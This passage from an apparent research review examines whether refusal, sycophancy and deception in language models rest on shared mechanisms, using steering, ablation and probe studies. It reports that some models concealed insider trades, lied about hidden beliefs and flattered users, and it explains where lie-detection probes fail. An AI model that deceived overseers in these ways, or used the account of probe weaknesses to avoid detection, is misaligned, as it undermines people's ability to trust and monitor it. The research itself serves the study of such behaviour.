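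A small invented model shows how steering can suggest one category while ablation suggests several. Suppose a model refuses whenever H + K is at least 5, where H is a signal of harm and K is a signal that it can't answer. For an ordinary request both are 0, and adding 5 to either produces a refusal, so the two signals look interchangeable under steering. Now set H to zero throughout, as an ablation would:

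| Request | H | K | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a weapon | 8 | 0 | refuses | answers |
| Summarise a book that doesn't exist | 0 | 7 | refuses | refuses |
| Transcribe a private phone call | 2 | 4 | refuses | answers |

Steering shows that both signals lead to the same final decision, and ablation shows which requests depend on which signal. A mixture of requests like the second and third would also explain why about half of Gemma's non-safety refusals survived ablation.

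So far this is a single dissociation. Ablating directions from the non-safety sets should spare safety refusals. In Llama it seemed to, removing 27 to 50 per cent of non-safety refusals and only 6 to 8 per cent of safety refusals. But the hate-speech direction had much the same effect, removing 37 per cent of non-safety refusals and 10 per cent of safety refusals. The test prompts were also ones that Qwen had refused, so Llama may have answered some of them before any ablation. In Gemma, the directions from individual sets had almost no effect, even on refusals of their own kind, so their failure to transfer can't show that the sets have separate mechanisms.

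Joad and colleagues also argue for a shared core. They report in their summary that a direction built from a mix of prompts from all 11 sets removes 70 to 87 per cent of refusals, depending on the model. In their appendix, however, those figures are for directions built in other ways, and the averages for the evenly mixed directions are 27 to 46 per cent. This still suggests some common component, but a weaker one than the summary implies.

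#### Shared and specific latents

The sparse autoencoder results suggest a shared core and parts specific to each kind of refusal. For each of the 11 prompt sets, Joad and colleagues ranked 16,384 latents in Gemma by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 latents were on all 11 lists. Others were on only one or a few lists and seemed to match particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers.

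The size of this core is uncertain. The shared pool of harmless prompts would raise the same latents in most of the lists, and lists this long may include many latents that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. The latents' labels also varied with the prompts. One latent seemed to represent requests for malware and private information in the crime set, but requests to translate or transcribe attached media in the unsupported set. The evidence that a smaller group influences refusal is stronger. Steering with the average direction of each set's top ten latents made refusals more common, while steering with random latents had much weaker effects.

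Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the differences between sets, since every set covered many subjects. Joad and colleagues also rewrote harmful prompts to keep the subject but invite a refusal based on inability, then built a new direction from them. Steering with that direction raised the number of refusals citing inability or the model's nature from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewritings the other way, towards safety, had small effects, and two others had none. The directions therefore track the grounds for refusing at least in part, though the evidence is uneven.

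### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Comparing refusals across benchmarks leaves many differences in wording between the prompts. To reduce these differences, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 213 matched groups of four prompts in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. One prompt might ask for the phone number of a character in a story, which the model should decline because no such number exists. A second might ask for the number of a resident in the user's building, which the model should decline for privacy. Each has a control with almost the same wording that asks about a target the model can properly help with, such as a public institution. The researchers kept a group only if all six models refused the first two prompts and answered both controls. Three of the models were standard releases, and three were versions the researchers had trained further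 on both kinds of refusal.

Subtracting each control from its refused partner removes most of the effect of topic and wording, and averaging the differences gives one direction for each kind of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a specific part, with a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine similarity c, as √((1 + c)/2) and √((1 − c)/2), so they are not additional evidence of a common part.

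One of their checks doesn't support the conclusion they draw from it. They found that activations for the two refused prompts were less similar than activations for the two controls, and concluded that shared wording could not explain the similarity between refusals. But the controls share their wording too, so we would expect the same result if wording were responsible. The subtraction is a better safeguard, but the instructions for writing both kinds of control favoured public institutions and the user's own records. Some of the agreement between the two directions could therefore come from both moving away from the same kind of ordinary target.

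#### Transfer in one direction

Son and colleagues trained probes to tell one kind of refused prompt from its controls, then tried them on the other kind. The accuracies at the layer of peak alignment were:

| Probe trained on | Tested on knowledge refusals | Tested on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | 0.95–0.96 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Safety refusals | 0.80–0.86 | 0.82–0.86 |

Guessing would give 0.5. The safety probes did about as well on knowledge refusals as on safety refusals, but the knowledge probes did poorly on safety refusals. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component and knowledge refusals rely more on a separate assessment of whether the question has an answer.

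The knowledge probes may also have learned to recognise invented names, which separate the probes' own examples very well but don't help with the safety prompts. Accuracy also depends on the probe's cut-off. If the cut-off is 10 and all safety refusals score 8 while their controls score 4, the probe ranks every pair correctly but has an accuracy of only 0.5. Reporting the AUROC as well would show how much of the asymmetry comes from a misplaced cut-off.

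#### Commit, then specify

Son and colleagues propose from these results that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The two directions agreed most between a quarter and halfway through the layers, and the component specific to knowledge refusals separated the two kinds of refusal sharply only near the end. Son and colleagues also multiplied the final-layer directions by the unembedding matrix to see which words each one favoured. The common direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions linked "presently" and "based" to knowledge refusals, and "illegal" and "privacy" to safety refusals.

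The order of the two stages is the least secure part of this account. The asymmetry between the probes was already present in early layers, so information that distinguishes the two kinds must exist well before the supposed second stage. Son and colleagues reply that the specific direction becomes explicit only late. However, they measured it with projections that increase with the length of the activation vectors. Residual-stream vectors usually get longer with depth, so this measure could exaggerate a late separation.

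Son and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour by steering the models on control prompts that the models would normally answer. Steering with either direction generally made refusals more common, strongly in the retrained Llama, moderately in Qwen and weakly in Gemma. In one example matched pair, the specific parts shifted the stated reason towards lack of information or towards safety. They didn't test whether ablating the common direction stops both kinds of refusal, so they showed that it can influence refusal but not that either kind depends on it. When they ablated attention heads, they measured the change in the activations, not in the replies.

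The main pattern also appeared in two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which had peak similarities of 0.78 and 0.72 and the same asymmetry between probes. It also held on a separate set of 125 matched examples and in models trained on the two kinds of refusal in the opposite order. All the prompts were single questions with a fairly clear reason to refuse, so the tests did not cover borderline requests or refusals that depend on earlier conversation.

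### How real the category is

Within the safety and policy group, how a model refuses one kind of request strongly predicts how it refuses another. For example, much of what is learned from how a model refuses to write hate speech should also hold for requests about crime. Predictions between refusals on different grounds are less reliable, and they seem to work better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the other way.

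Different kinds of refusal share part of their causal mechanism. The evidence favours separate assessments of harm, missing information and inability, followed by a common step that turns these signals into a refusal. Treating refusal as one category is therefore reasonable for someone who wants to detect refusals of any kind. A developer who wants a model to decline fewer difficult questions without accepting more harmful requests should split the category, because changing the common step would probably affect both.

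The category is moderately stable across models. Arditi and colleagues found the single direction for harmful requests in all 13 models they tested, and Son and colleagues found the overlap between knowledge and safety refusals in every model they tried. The details varied more. For example, some of Llama's safety refusals remained, and Gemma responded weakly to steering. Most of the evidence on different grounds comes from open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are much smaller and less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

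Neither Joad and colleagues nor Son and colleagues tried activation patching, which would test more directly whether the two kinds of refusal share this step. If they do, patching activations from either kind into a harmless control prompt should make the model refuse it, and activations from later layers should also carry over the reason for refusing.

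## Sycophancy: agreement and praise come apart

Every refusal ends with the model declining something, but sycophantic responses have no common outcome. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives the popular definition of sycophancy as a tendency to match a user's beliefs at the expense of truthful answers. That definition covers a model that abandons a correct sum to agree with the user. Researchers also use the word for a model that calls a dull poem brilliant, which the definition doesn't cover because a poem's quality has no correct answer to check against.

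*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the sycophantic behaviours they studied by whether they concerned the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they were explicit or showed only in tone, framing or omission. Explicit agreement with a checkable error appeared in 44 papers, explicit praise of the user's abilities or work in 12, and implicit deference to the user's abilities in one. Benchmarks built on different behaviours can give opposite results. Of the models tested, Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic on SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests validation and framing in personal advice.

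Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours. While 94.3 per cent of the researchers agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, the reliability of a single rater was only 0.184. Differences between the behaviours therefore accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in ratings, and disagreement and inconsistency among the raters accounted for the rest. The average rating had a reliability of 0.960, but this is high because there were so many raters (106 × 0.184 / (1 + 105 × 0.184) = 0.960), and it doesn't show that any two researchers mean the same thing by "sycophancy".

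### One grid, three behaviours

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared two sycophantic behaviours, agreement and praise, with genuine agreement. Their grid classifies each answer by whether it matches the user's claim and whether it is correct:

| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the user's claim | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Differs from the user's claim | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

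Praise varies independently, so any of these answers can come with "You are brilliant". The knowledge filter described in the first section rules out ignorance as an explanation for the sycophantic agreement. Besides the arithmetic problems, there were eight datasets of about 4,000 items each, covering the countries that cities are in, the meanings of Spanish words, negated versions of both, two kinds of size comparison, common claims and counterfactual claims.

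Each behaviour's direction was a difference in means, computed from activations at the end of the response. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had AUROCs of about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 and above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. Praise was already separable by layer 8. In the early layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, disagreement was almost perfectly distinguishable from agreement, but only 53 per cent of agreements were assigned to the right kind. In late layers, 93 per cent were.

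Across the nine datasets, the main directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in Qwen's early layers. This fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 in every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, had the same pattern.

Two directions with low cosine similarity can still affect the same behaviour. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes work in which steering towards a doubtful or scrutinising persona reduced sycophancy 68 to 98 per cent as much as steering along a dedicated direction, although the two directions were largely independent. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested for such overlap by steering. Averaged over Qwen3-30B's layers, the sycophantic-agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage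 points and the next most affected behaviour by 1.0. The corresponding figures were 10.4 and 1.5 in Qwen3-4B, and 7.1 and 0.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering praise in Llama was less selective, changing praise by 38.8 points and one kind of agreement by 7.9.

### Could agreement and truth explain the results?

The main steering experiment is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because the model already agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones before steering. Genuine agreement therefore had no room to rise, and sycophantic agreement had almost no room to fall. Vennemeyer and colleagues raised sycophantic agreement and lowered genuine agreement, but a single signal for both kinds of agreement could explain these selective effects. Raising it would increase only sycophantic agreement, and lowering it would reduce mainly genuine agreement.

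A harder test used questions that people often get wrong, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport, without the knowledge filter. Here the unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8 per cent of its responses and with true claims in 6.2 per cent, so both rates could move either way:

| Steering | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Towards sycophantic agreement | 52.7% | 6.3% |
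| Towards genuine agreement | 50.7% | 9.1% |

Between the last two rows, sycophantic agreement falls and genuine agreement rises. A single signal that moved both in the same direction could not produce this result. The evidence therefore favours at least two signals, but it is modest, because sycophantic agreement differs by only about 49 of 2,451 responses.

Neither signal has to be specific to sycophancy. Imagine a model that gives each possible answer A points if it matches the user's claim and T points if it is true, then outputs the answer with the highest total. Steering towards sycophantic agreement raises A and lowers T, and steering away from genuine agreement lowers both:

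| Steering | A | T | When the user's claim is false | When the user's claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | Correct answer wins, 5 to 2 | Model agrees, 7 to 0 |
| Towards sycophantic agreement | 4 | 3 | User's answer wins, 4 to 3 | Model agrees, 7 to 0 |
| Away from genuine agreement | −2 | 1 | Correct answer wins, with 1 | Another answer wins, 0 to −1 |

Each intervention changes only the behaviour it targets, although the model has nothing but a general signal for agreement and another for truth.

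The same two signals can reproduce the geometry. With agreement on one axis and truth on the other, sycophantic agreement is at (1, −1), genuine agreement at (1, 1), correct disagreement at (−1, 1) and incorrect disagreement at (−1, −1). Subtracting the average of the other three points gives a direction of (4/3, −4/3) for sycophantic agreement and (4/3, 4/3) for genuine agreement, and the cosine similarity between them is 0. If the early layers do not yet represent which answers are true, every truth coordinate there is 0 and the cosine similarity is 1. The observed fall from 0.99 to 0.07 fits this account well.

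Some of the controls rule out simpler explanations. A direction that tracked falsehood alone would give sycophantic agreement and incorrect disagreement the same score. With equal numbers in the four cells, its AUROC could not exceed 0.83, well below the observed 0.97. The negated statements make it harder to succeed by recognising associated words, such as "Paris" and "France". But the knowledge filter doesn't separate truth from sycophancy, and may make truth easier to read from the activations. Removing the genuine-agreement directions left sycophantic agreement detectable. The same would happen in the two-signal model, where the directions are at right angles. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

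The example responses also seem to have been scripted, since the unsteered model rarely agreed with a false claim. The directions may therefore reflect how the model encodes a false answer in its input rather than how it generates one.

A more direct comparison suggests that truth accounts for part of the sycophancy direction. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranked attention heads by their contribution to a sycophancy direction and to a direction separating true statements from false ones. Across twelve models, the two rankings shared 40 to 87 per cent of their top heads. On the leading shared heads, the cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, so the directions were related but not identical.

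### A user's opinion as one source among others

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that contrasting correct with incorrect opinions, as that study did, probably finds heads that reflect truthfulness. They instead compared the same question with and without a mistaken opinion from the user. As a control, they swapped the letters of two answer options, which changes the letter the model should output without introducing an opinion.

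In Llama-3.1-8B, patching some heads from layer 17 onwards affected the answer in both comparisons. Patching a group of earlier heads affected it only when the user had stated an opinion. Probes on those earlier heads recovered the user's answer much better than the correct one, so the heads seem to represent the user's opinion rather than whether it is correct. Ablating a few of them removed most of the sycophantic agreement with little loss of accuracy. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

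Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, but only four were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?". Several heads involved in this second case encoded the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress it. Adopting the user's answer and abandoning one's own may therefore need separate categories, even though both count as sycophantic agreement.

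The opinion heads might also respond to claims from anyone, not just the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested a related possibility by setting 1,000 weights to zero in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They chose weights whose removal should reduce agreement with users' false claims but preserve ordinary answers. Sycophantic agreement fell, and general abilities were largely unaffected. But the models also became less likely to revise an answer when an expert, a reference work or a tool contradicted it, even when the source was right.

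When they repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85 per cent when they repeated the original selection with new examples. The two mechanisms therefore overlap substantially but not completely. This supports the regrouping suggested in the second section, which groups agreement with users partly with the use of other information in the prompt.

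The behaviour of larger models fits this account. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates rose to 27 and 98 per cent. Half the suggestions corrected the model's mistakes, so a low sycophancy score may partly reflect an unwillingness to accept good evidence.

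Shapira and colleagues found that the effects of their intervention did not consistently carry over to excessively positive feedback on users' work or excessive validation of users' moral views. This is useful evidence for treating praise separately from agreement because it doesn't depend on praise that researchers wrote.

### What the praise experiments measure

Vennemeyer and colleagues inserted praise into the responses, so their praise direction could be tracking wording. To control for this, they varied the adjectives and sentence structures and included look-alikes such as "That's a passable question" and "You are not exceptional". These controls make it unlikely that the direction detects only an opening remark or a particular word, but they don't rule out a general signal for positive language.

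The steering test has the same limitation. The model completed the phrase "you are", and a classifier labelled the adjective as negative, neutral or positive, so a direction that made all adjectives more positive would pass. The low cosine similarity with agreement is also partly due to the design, which varied praise and agreement independently. Inserting remarks about the weather would be a useful control, because they might give a direction with equally low cosine similarity to both kinds of agreement.

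The study counted all praise as sycophantic. To make this reasonable, its prompts introduced the user as a professor, for whom praise over a simple sum would be excessive. The experiment separates praise from agreement, but because it includes no praise counted as deserved, it can't show whether the model distinguishes deserved praise from flattery. A better test would use flattery that the model produced unprompted. The study's two outside benchmarks don't provide this test, since both measure agreement.

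### Three modes or three prompts?

Labels that come from the prompt can create an even more misleading separation. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) proposes three modes of sycophancy, based on warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance, and studies them in Gemma-2-9B using 948 situations involving social pressure. A language model that saw only the replies identified their source correctly 57.8 per cent of the time, while the activations separated the modes perfectly. This seems to show different mechanisms behind similar behaviour, but the separation could come from the prompts used to label the modes.

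However, the labels were the system prompts. Each situation appeared with several fixed descriptions of a persona, such as someone who values social harmony or someone who fears disapproval. Jain and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Perfect separation therefore shows that the activations depend on which description the model has just read. Activations for descriptions of a baker, a pilot and a nurse would probably separate just as well.

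The two accuracies are not comparable either. The language model chose among five conditions, including a neutral persona and one opposed to sycophancy, so random guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time, while the probes were trained on labelled activations.

A further experiment removed the personas and used 80 new scenarios. Probes trained on these distinguished the three modes with 96.7 per cent accuracy at layer 18, but each mode had its own type of scenario, so the probes could have been detecting the subject matter rather than the mode. Warmth scenarios involved a vulnerable person, approval scenarios offered a social reward, and conflict scenarios included someone hostile.

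Transfer from the personas to the scenarios is more informative. At layer 18, a probe trained on the personas was 35 per cent accurate on the scenarios, where guessing would give 33 per cent. When the two sets were standardised separately, accuracy rose to 58 per cent at layer 18 and 82 per cent at layer 22, the best of six layers. The probe therefore detects something that the two sets share, but this could be themes such as warmth and threat.

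The causal evidence provides little support for treating the modes as separate. Removing a mode's main directions had less than 7 per cent of the effect of removing the layer's entire output, after allowing for random directions. Of 96 attention heads, 26 mattered more for the warmth persona, but none was specific to either of the other two personas.

### Unified in one model, divided in another

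*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) labelled replies by their content rather than by how the prompt instructed the model to behave. In each conversation, the user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, the assistant disagreed, and the user pushed back with a phrase such as "No, that's not right." The model's next reply was labelled sycophantic if it accepted the false claim or endorsed the opinion.

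They fitted probes and steering directions to one subtype and tried them on the other:

| Test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of factual probe on factual replies | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| AUROC of factual probe on opinion replies | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| AUROC of opinion probe on opinion replies | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| AUROC of opinion probe on factual replies | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Range of factual sycophancy under its own direction | 68 points | 22 points |
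| Range of factual sycophancy under the opinion direction | 64 points | 11 points |
| Range of opinion sycophancy under its own direction | 80 points | 59 points |
| Range of opinion sycophancy under the factual direction | 82 points | 19 points |
| Cosine similarity of the two directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, each direction worked about as well on the other subtype as on its own. In Llama, the other subtype's direction had a third to a half of the effect of the matching one. The Llama result favours a split between the subtypes, but it is not a clean double dissociation.

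Wording could explain some of the difference between the models. A classifier given only the text of Gemma's replies had AUROCs of 0.97 for factual and 0.91 for opinion sycophancy, close to the probes' 0.98 and 0.93. The text classifier for Llama scored lower, at 0.88 and 0.84. Published examples of Gemma's replies include "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" after a factual dispute and "You're right to push back" after a dispute about opinion. Gemma's apparently unified direction for the two kinds of sycophancy may partly encode this way of conceding.

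Each model was also tested on its own replies, so the two sets of text differed. Running both models on the same conversations would help separate differences in wording from differences in mechanism, as would training the text classifier on one subtype and testing it on the other.

If the difference survives those checks, whether factual and opinion sycophancy share a mechanism depends on the model. The broader category can describe behaviour equally well in Gemma and Llama, yet be causally unified in Gemma and divided in Llama. We therefore can't assume that an intervention on one kind of sycophancy will also affect the other.

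The separation of praise from agreement is more stable, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found it in all five of their models. But a direction found in one model may not have a counterpart in another. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports that two small models had no usable direction for giving in to a user.

Steering Gemma away from factual sycophancy should also reduce its opinion sycophancy, but a developer using Llama would have to check whether the same holds. Baez and colleagues reduced Llama's factual sycophancy to 9 per cent and its opinion sycophancy to 7 per cent by using two directions with separate strengths. With one combined direction, the lowest rates were 11 and 14 per cent respectively. Some of the improvement may come from having more combinations of strengths to try.

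A model's behaviour in one subtype was also a poor guide to its behaviour in the other. Before steering, and excluding unclear replies, Gemma gave in on 74 per cent of the factual disputes and 26 per cent of the disputes about opinion. Llama gave in on 34 and 44 per cent respectively. Gemma would therefore rank as more sycophantic than Llama on a benchmark of factual disputes, but less sycophantic on a benchmark of disputes about opinion.

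## Deception: from misleading outputs to a mechanism that misleads

The definition of deception refers to what a model holds true and why it outputs something else, so a transcript and an answer key aren't enough to identify it, though they are enough to identify agreement with a false claim. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They compare it with deception in animals, such as a stick insect that misleads predators by its shape or an opossum that plays dead by instinct. Of these examples and a poker player's bluff, only the bluff is strategic, because the player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes and would act differently if the opponent had seen the cards. A language model trained to give wrong answers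 to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates the problem by describing a system that flips two coins. One decides whether the system says it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it says it will admit this to the user. With fair coins, it says a quarter of the time that it will trade and conceal the trade. Judged by its outputs alone, it is deceitful a quarter of the time, yet nothing in it responds to what the user will believe. If the coins were biased so that one chose trading and the other chose concealment 90 per cent of the time, the figure would rise to 81 per cent, but the system would still have no mechanism for deception.

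### Four mistakes about misleading outputs

Shkolnikov calls an output deceit only if it misrepresents what the system knows and the system intends both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. The paper describes four ways of finding deceit where there may be none, and tests each in two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

**Deferred commitment** is the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier hidden choice. Shkolnikov showed the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same transcript at that point, and therefore the same internal state, so the hidden choice could not differ between runs. When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. If a model had settled on the same option in every run, its answers should have concentrated on that option.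 This did happen in a control where the prompt stated the secret choice, and that option received about 99.9 per cent of the probability.

An earlier study of a similar game interpreted changing answers as a drift in the model's beliefs. Shkolnikov found comparable drift when the prompt only told the model to choose a secret, and almost none when the prompt stated the secret. Inconsistent answers in such a game are therefore poor evidence that the model lied about its secret.

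**Selection misattribution** is the mistake of assuming that the model favoured whatever it output. In one test, Gemma and Qwen read an equipment log with seven warnings and had to say whether it recorded more than five. Under ordinary sampling settings, a false answer was possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher score.

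However, the answer a model ranks first is a coarse measure of its preference. A model that gives a lie a probability of 1 per cent and one that gives it 49 per cent both rank the truth first, but the second will mislead people far more often. Changes in the probability of a lie are more informative, especially if they depend on whether the lie could succeed.

**Utility misattribution** is the mistake of assuming that a model favours a falsehood because it will mislead someone. Shkolnikov tested for this mistake with a stock-trading scenario from earlier research. The model plays a trading system that receives a tip about a merger, trades on it and reports to a manager. Concealing the tip can mislead the manager only if she does not already know about it. With the payoff held neutral, the preference for concealment was higher when she did not know than when she did, by 33 percentage points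 in Gemma and 13 in Qwen.

This is the best evidence in the study for a mechanism sensitive to misleading someone, but the effect was much larger with positively framed questions (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than with negatively framed ones (8 and 1). The effect might also have arisen because the prompt in which Amy knew about the tip repeated that Alpha had received it, which could make a truthful answer more likely regardless of who knew. A follow-up on the wording of Amy's belief was inconclusive. Giving the same knowledge to a colleague who never reads the report could help test whether the repetition explains the effect.

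The goal assigned to Alpha explained less of the behaviour. An instruction to maximise quarterly returns raised concealment in Gemma by 12 points when concealment protected the gains, and by 3 points when concealment forfeited them. The increases for Qwen were 9 and 4 points. If the models were pursuing returns, the instruction should have reduced concealment in the second case. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below the required standard.

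**Emergence misattribution** is the mistake of concluding that the model devised a deceptive strategy by itself. In one version of the trading prompt, Alpha had an objective and disclosure would reverse the trade. Another version added the tactic of attributing the trade to public analysis, which increased the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The increase was 36 points in Gemma and 29 in Qwen when the models reasoned first and Shkolnikov cut off their reasoning before they stated an answer.

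Where a strategy came from matters more for whether the model has goals of its own than for whether deception is a causally unified category, since the same mechanism can arise in different ways. Shkolnikov acknowledges that none of these experiments could show that an objective is the model's own, because training and the prompt can explain everything the model did.

### Was the model lying?

Researchers who build detectors often set aside the intent to mislead and look for lies, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's belief as what the model consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie. This working definition avoids the philosophical question of what belief is, but it assumes that the belief stays the same under pressure.

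Smith and colleagues give examples where that assumption looks doubtful. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. But it almost always abandoned the fictional characters in an honesty benchmark when they invited it to stop role-playing. Neither is a clear case of lying, because the Qwen prompt may have changed the model's beliefs about itself, and the benchmark prompt may have led it to write fiction.

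Training a model to lie creates the same difficulty. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they denied. One model was supposed to secretly know that its user was female, but it assumed the user was male in 23 per cent of tests. The researchers therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning stated the hidden belief. One of these used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

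Even with better labels, the probes detected lies poorly in the new models. One probe, trained on honest and dishonest instructions, had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but 0.52 on the new models. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.) A probe that read the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

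The first probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a misplaced cut-off caused some of its apparent failure. To test whether training had caused the rest, Cooney and colleagues prompted the original models to keep the secret about gender. The first probe still did poorly, which suggests that it has difficulty with this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe recovered to 0.85, so training is the more likely cause of that probe's failure.

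### One detector for many kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, a benchmark released by Kretschmar and colleagues in 2025, tests whether lie detectors work across different kinds of lie. According to Al Zami and colleagues, it contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in seven datasets. The lies include false claims about the model's own identity, concealed insider trades and deliberately wrong answers to hazardous questions. In the hardest dataset, a model that has been shown to know the answer to a hazardous question denies knowing it. One of the benchmark's probes had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset in Llama-3.3-70B.

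The probe scored so far below 0.5 that reversing its sign would give 0.88, so it was responding to something that accompanied lies in its training data but honesty here. Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe built the same way scored 0.11 at the layer the benchmark used and 0.94 at the middle layer. Most of the lies denied knowledge and most of the honest answers did not, so checking only a reply's wording for such a denial gave an AUROC of 0.92.

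Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found the same reversal in a Mistral model. A probe applied after a follow-up question scored 0.12 on the denied-knowledge dataset when they trained it on other lies, and 0.95 when they trained it on half of that dataset. The activations therefore distinguished these lies from honest answers, but the probe trained on other lies had learned a distinction that did not carry over to them. When they trained separately on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, the best type of lie to train on depended on the dataset and the layer.

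In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model honest or deceptive instructions, then supplied the same statement as its reply. The choice of training prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.5 per cent for the set of facts. The researchers conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent. But only the instruction differed between the two classes, so a probe that merely recognised the instruction could give the same result.

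They then compared probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement raised this by 0.032, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is somewhat inflated because they chose each probe on the same data they used to score it. Still, some probes did suit particular datasets. The best probe on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance.

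The evidence for several kinds of deception is weaker than it looks because the probes were not all distinct. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. On artificial examples of 16 types of deception, the matching probe was among the top three for only eight types. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that part of what the probes detect may be a shared signal of deceptive intent.

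### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most training examples come from models told to deceive, but the deception that worries developers usually occurs without such an instruction. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. The spontaneous examples came from scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive but left the choice open. At layer 35, the directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

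Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best probe trained on instructed deception had 0.918 on spontaneous deception. Transfer was far more uneven for probes that also classified the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, they recognised only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions.

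Steering with the instructed direction usually had a stronger effect. On spontaneous prompts, it raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. However, the spontaneous direction changed omission more on the same prompts. The instructed direction may work well partly because it encodes "you have been told to lie", which is an effective way to produce lies, but spontaneous lies may arise differently.

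Probes detected deception best on the tokens of the response, but the most effective directions for steering came from the last token of the prompt. At that token, probes could barely predict which spontaneous cases would turn out deceptive, with an AUROC of 0.60. These directions differ from the inverted ones described earlier, which detected a concept and suppressed it. The study covers one model, and a small language model scored the replies. Steering with random directions also turned 35 per cent of spontaneous fabrications honest, compared with 97 per cent for the instructed direction and 86 per cent for the spontaneous one.

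### Role-play as a confound

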